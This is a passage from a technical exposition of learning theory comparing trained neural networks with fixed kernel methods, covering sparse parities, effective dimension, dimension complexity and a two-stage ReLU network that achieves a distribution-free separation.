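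These two norms exaggerate the statistical advantage, because a unit that can point in any direction can also give larger outputs. The usual norm-based guarantees for the union grow with the product of the squared variation norm and the squared input length, which is about 15,700 here. For the fixed kernel, the corresponding product is at least 161,700. The union's product grows in proportion to d and the kernel's in proportion to d³, so the ratio between them increases as bits are added, reaching about 1,000 at 1,000 bits.

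Neither figure is the number of examples the task requires. With 30 examples, the expected number of wrong triples that fit every label is 161,699/2³⁰, or about 0.00015, so a program that tries all triples will almost certainly find the right one. This doesn't show that gradient descent can find it. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proves that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer learns sparse parities under certain input distributions. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under some conditions, gradient descent can reach a small error only if a related tangent kernel does at least somewhat better than guessing. That result is compatible with the counting bound, which allows a kernel with few features a small advantage over guessing.

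### When a fixed kernel keeps up

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, gave an early proof that a trained network can beat every kernel method. Their target functions have the form F(x) + αG(F(x)), where F is a simple signal, G is a more complicated function, and α is small. A three-layer residual network, in which a shortcut carries the first hidden layer's output past the second, can learn F in one layer and use the result to learn G(F) in the next. A kernel method has to learn the composite function directly from x.

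In Allen-Zhu and Li's main example, F is linear and G is a polynomial of degree k. Under any input distribution, the network reaches a squared-error risk of about α^3.9 with N examples, where N is proportional to the input dimension. Under certain simple distributions, a kernel machine has a risk above α² for at least 99% of the targets, even with on the order of N^(k/2) examples. For α = 0.1, the two risks are about 0.00013 and 0.01. They compare this with CIFAR-10 results at the time, when residual networks reached 96% accuracy, random-feature kernels 85% and tangent kernels 77%.

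They also tested whether training finds low-norm solutions like those in Bach's analysis. For polynomials of degree 6 that depend on six of 40 coordinates, they could construct by hand a two-layer network with small weights. With 5,000 examples, stochastic gradient descent never found a network with a comparable norm, despite an exhaustive search over widths, learning rates and weight penalties.

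On other tasks, kernels do nearly as well as networks. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this by the structure of the inputs. In their model, the target depends on d₀ of d directions. The inputs have variance r² in each of these signal directions and 1 in each of the others. For kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs, the important quantity is the effective dimension,

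d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

Kernel regression learns the part of the target up to degree ℓ once the number of examples exceeds about d_eff^ℓ. For d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and a target of degree 4, as in their simulations, this gives:

| Variance r² of the signal directions | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 4, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10¹² |
| 8 | 128 | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| 64 | 16 | 65,536 |

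In the last row, the signal directions hold about half of the total variance, and the kernel does as well as one given the relevant directions in advance. The parities on uniform bits resemble the first row because no input direction stands out without the labels.

Ghorbani and colleagues think photographs are closer to the last row, because low frequencies dominate both the images and their labels. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a two-layer network and the kernel methods had similar accuracy. When the researchers added noise to the high frequencies of the training and test images, the kernel methods' accuracy fell rapidly and the network's fell much less. Replacing the low frequencies with noise had a similar effect on Fashion-MNIST, and also on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks. In the simulations, the network's test error also rose as the variance r² fell, but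 more slowly than the kernel's.

### Is the advantage tied to the input distribution?

The counting bound needs an input distribution under which the targets are orthonormal. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether the advantage of networks disappears if the network has to succeed under every input distribution. They posed this open problem at that year's Conference on Learning Theory, in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*

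The dimension complexity of a class of targets with values ±1 is the smallest number of fixed features such that every target in the class is the sign of some linear combination of them at every input. For example, discs in the plane have dimension complexity at most 4, since a point x lies inside the disc with centre c and radius r when r² − |x|² + 2c·x − |c|² is positive, and this expression is a linear combination of 1, x₁, x₂ and |x|². The class of all parities on d bits has dimension complexity exponential in d.

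Suppose a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters, trained by T steps of stochastic gradient descent, reaches an expected error rate below ¼ on every target of a class under every input distribution. In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the dimension complexity of the class is then at most a constant times T·S.

Their AI system for research in learning theory proved partial results in that direction. One result covers two-layer networks without offsets and targets that change sign when the input does. Since max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0) = t, the odd part of such a network is linear, so if the network learns every target accurately enough, the raw inputs are already sufficient features. The same identity shows that the formula for x₁x₂x₃ needs its offsets, because without them a two-layer ReLU network has zero correlation with a three-bit parity under uniform bits.

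In general the answer is no, as a simple class of functions shows. The input is m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits. Each block has an unknown conjunction, a list of conditions such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off" that must all hold. The target is +1 if at least one conjunction is true, and −1 otherwise.

In *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, Patel (2026) derives a lower bound on the number of features needed for this class from a theorem of Razborov and Sherstov. Razborov and Sherstov constructed a table of signs with a row for every input and a column for each of many targets in the class (up to a change of sign throughout). They proved that any matrix of numbers with the same signs has rank at least 2^(cm), for some constant c > 0. If linear combinations of p features represented every target, their values would form such a matrix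 with rank at most p, so p is at least 2^(cm).

Patel also shows that a statistical-query algorithm, which isn't a neural network, can learn the class with far fewer steps. Such an algorithm uses averages over the data, each given with a small error, instead of individual examples. If the labels are nearly balanced, some block's conjunction must be true on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. Predicting with that conjunction alone is then right with probability at least ½ + 1/(5m), or 52% for m = 10. For each block, existing algorithms can find a predictor, not necessarily a conjunction, that is about as accurate as the block's best conjunction. Boosting then combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one. The number of queries is exponential in m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, instead of in m.

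### Barzilai's two-stage network

In October 2026, Barzilai, in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class. The network has J hidden units for each block, and each unit sees only its own block. Every bit appears twice in the input, once as itself and once negated, so a block has 2m² literals, of which exactly m² are true. The hidden weights start as small Gaussian numbers and the offsets are spread over a wide range. Training has two stages:

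1. The hidden layer takes a single gradient step on a batch of B examples. The step uses only the sign of each derivative, so every hidden weight and offset moves by 1 or stays where it is. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds separate Gaussian noise to each unit's offset for each example.
2. The hidden layer is frozen, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains the output weights, whose length it keeps below a limit. This problem is convex.

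The noise makes a few units active on only a small group of positive examples. For such a unit with a positive output weight, the step adds 1 to the weight of every literal that is true in at least one example of the group. Since every input has the same number of true literals, the unit then computes max(b − count, 0), up to a small random term, where b is a random constant and count is the number of literals that are true in the new input but false in every example of the group.

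Suppose the conjunction on a block of four bits is "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off", and a group contains two examples that satisfy it, 1001 and 1100. The only literals that are false in both examples are "bit 1 is off" and "bit 3 is on". On a new input, the unit therefore counts how many conditions of the conjunction fail. The count is 0 for 1101 and 2 for 0110.

With larger blocks, a small group usually leaves extra literals in the count, so the proof uses a cutoff r. For each block, the batch very probably contains a group of about 2m²/r examples for which few inputs that satisfy the conjunction have a count above r. Combining units with different offsets removes inputs whose count exceeds r. The small random weights then supply a polynomial that equals 1 when no condition fails and is close to 0 when between 1 and r conditions fail. Doubling the sum of these block functions and subtracting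 1 gives a positive output if some conjunction is true and a negative one otherwise, except on a small share of inputs.

The logarithm of the required width has one part proportional to m²/r, because units with exactly the right noise are rare, and another proportional to √r, from the degree of the polynomial. They balance at r = m^(4/3), where both are m^(2/3). For m = 1,000, that means r = 10,000 and 100 for each part, before constants and logarithms. For any error rate ε below ¼, the network learns every target in the class under every input distribution, and the total training time is at most

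exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))),

whereas the dimension complexity is at least 2^(cm). In terms of a time budget R, Barzilai can choose m so that training takes at most R steps and the number of fixed features is at least R to a power that grows like (log R)^(1/3). No polynomial in R can bound that.

The gap appears only at very large sizes. If every hidden constant were 1 and ε were 0.1, the training time would fall below 2^m only once m reached about 3 × 10⁸, where a single input has more than 10²⁵ bits.

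### How much the separation says about learned features

The network's blocks match those of the target, whereas a fully connected network would have to discover them from the data. The comparison is still fair to fixed features, because the lower bound covers every feature map, including those designed around the same blocks. But Barzilai answers the question for a "natural" network and algorithm, not for the version that Zhang and colleagues state, with full connections and plain stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary gradient descent without added noise can achieve a similar separation.

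A more serious limitation is that the theorem still holds if we replace every label in the first stage with +1. A unit whose noise selects a group of examples then becomes a counter for that group, whatever the true labels are. The groups needed for the proof still appear, each with the same probability as before, and the second stage works as it did. The hidden layer's features then depend only on random numbers and a batch of unlabelled inputs. A kernel machine with these features learns the class just as efficiently, so the result doesn't separate networks from kernels that adapt to the inputs.

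This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because dimension complexity requires one feature map for all input distributions and the right sign at every input. Here the features change with the batch, and the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs. Kamath and colleagues' earlier example showed how large the difference between exact and approximate representation can be. The three-bit parity result is stronger in both respects, since it holds even when the kernel is chosen using the input distribution and only has to approximate the target. However, it depends on the bits being uniform.

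Gradient training also has limits, some of which follow from Bessel's inequality. At the start of training, the part of a unit's gradient that depends on the target is essentially an average of the label times some function g(x). If g has mean square 1, its squared correlations with N orthonormal targets average at most 1/N. For parities of 3 out of 100 bits, a typical correlation is therefore at most about 0.0025. For parities of 50 out of 100 bits, N is about 10²⁹ and a typical correlation is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so distinguishing it from zero would take around 10²⁹ examples. Fixed features fail on these dense parities, and Barzilai notes that the field strongly believes standard gradient training of practical networks fails on them too. Gaussian elimination solves them easily, and specially designed networks can simulate it, so the open problem is limited to natural networks.

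Even when a network does learn features from the labels, they don't always improve its predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, analyse very wide networks without nonlinearities after one gradient step. If K is the table of inner products between training inputs and y the vector of labels, the step changes each hidden layer's table from K to

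K + c·K y yᵀ K,

where c grows with the learning rate and with the depth of the layer. Kernel regression with the new table gives the old predictor multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This partly reverses the shrinkage that the norm penalty causes, but it also amplifies noise.

In Bhandarkar and Hanin's model, the labels are a noisy linear function of the inputs, which have extra variance γ in one direction. If the inputs have equal variance in all directions, or if the extra variance lies in a direction unrelated to the target, the learned features never beat the original kernel with the best penalty. With one example for every five dimensions and γ = 10, they prove that the learned features do better when the signal-to-noise ratio is between about 0.13 and 0.48. Their condition requires a ratio above 0.06, however large γ is. These results cover a single step in a linear network, so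 they don't carry over directly to a fully trained ReLU layer.
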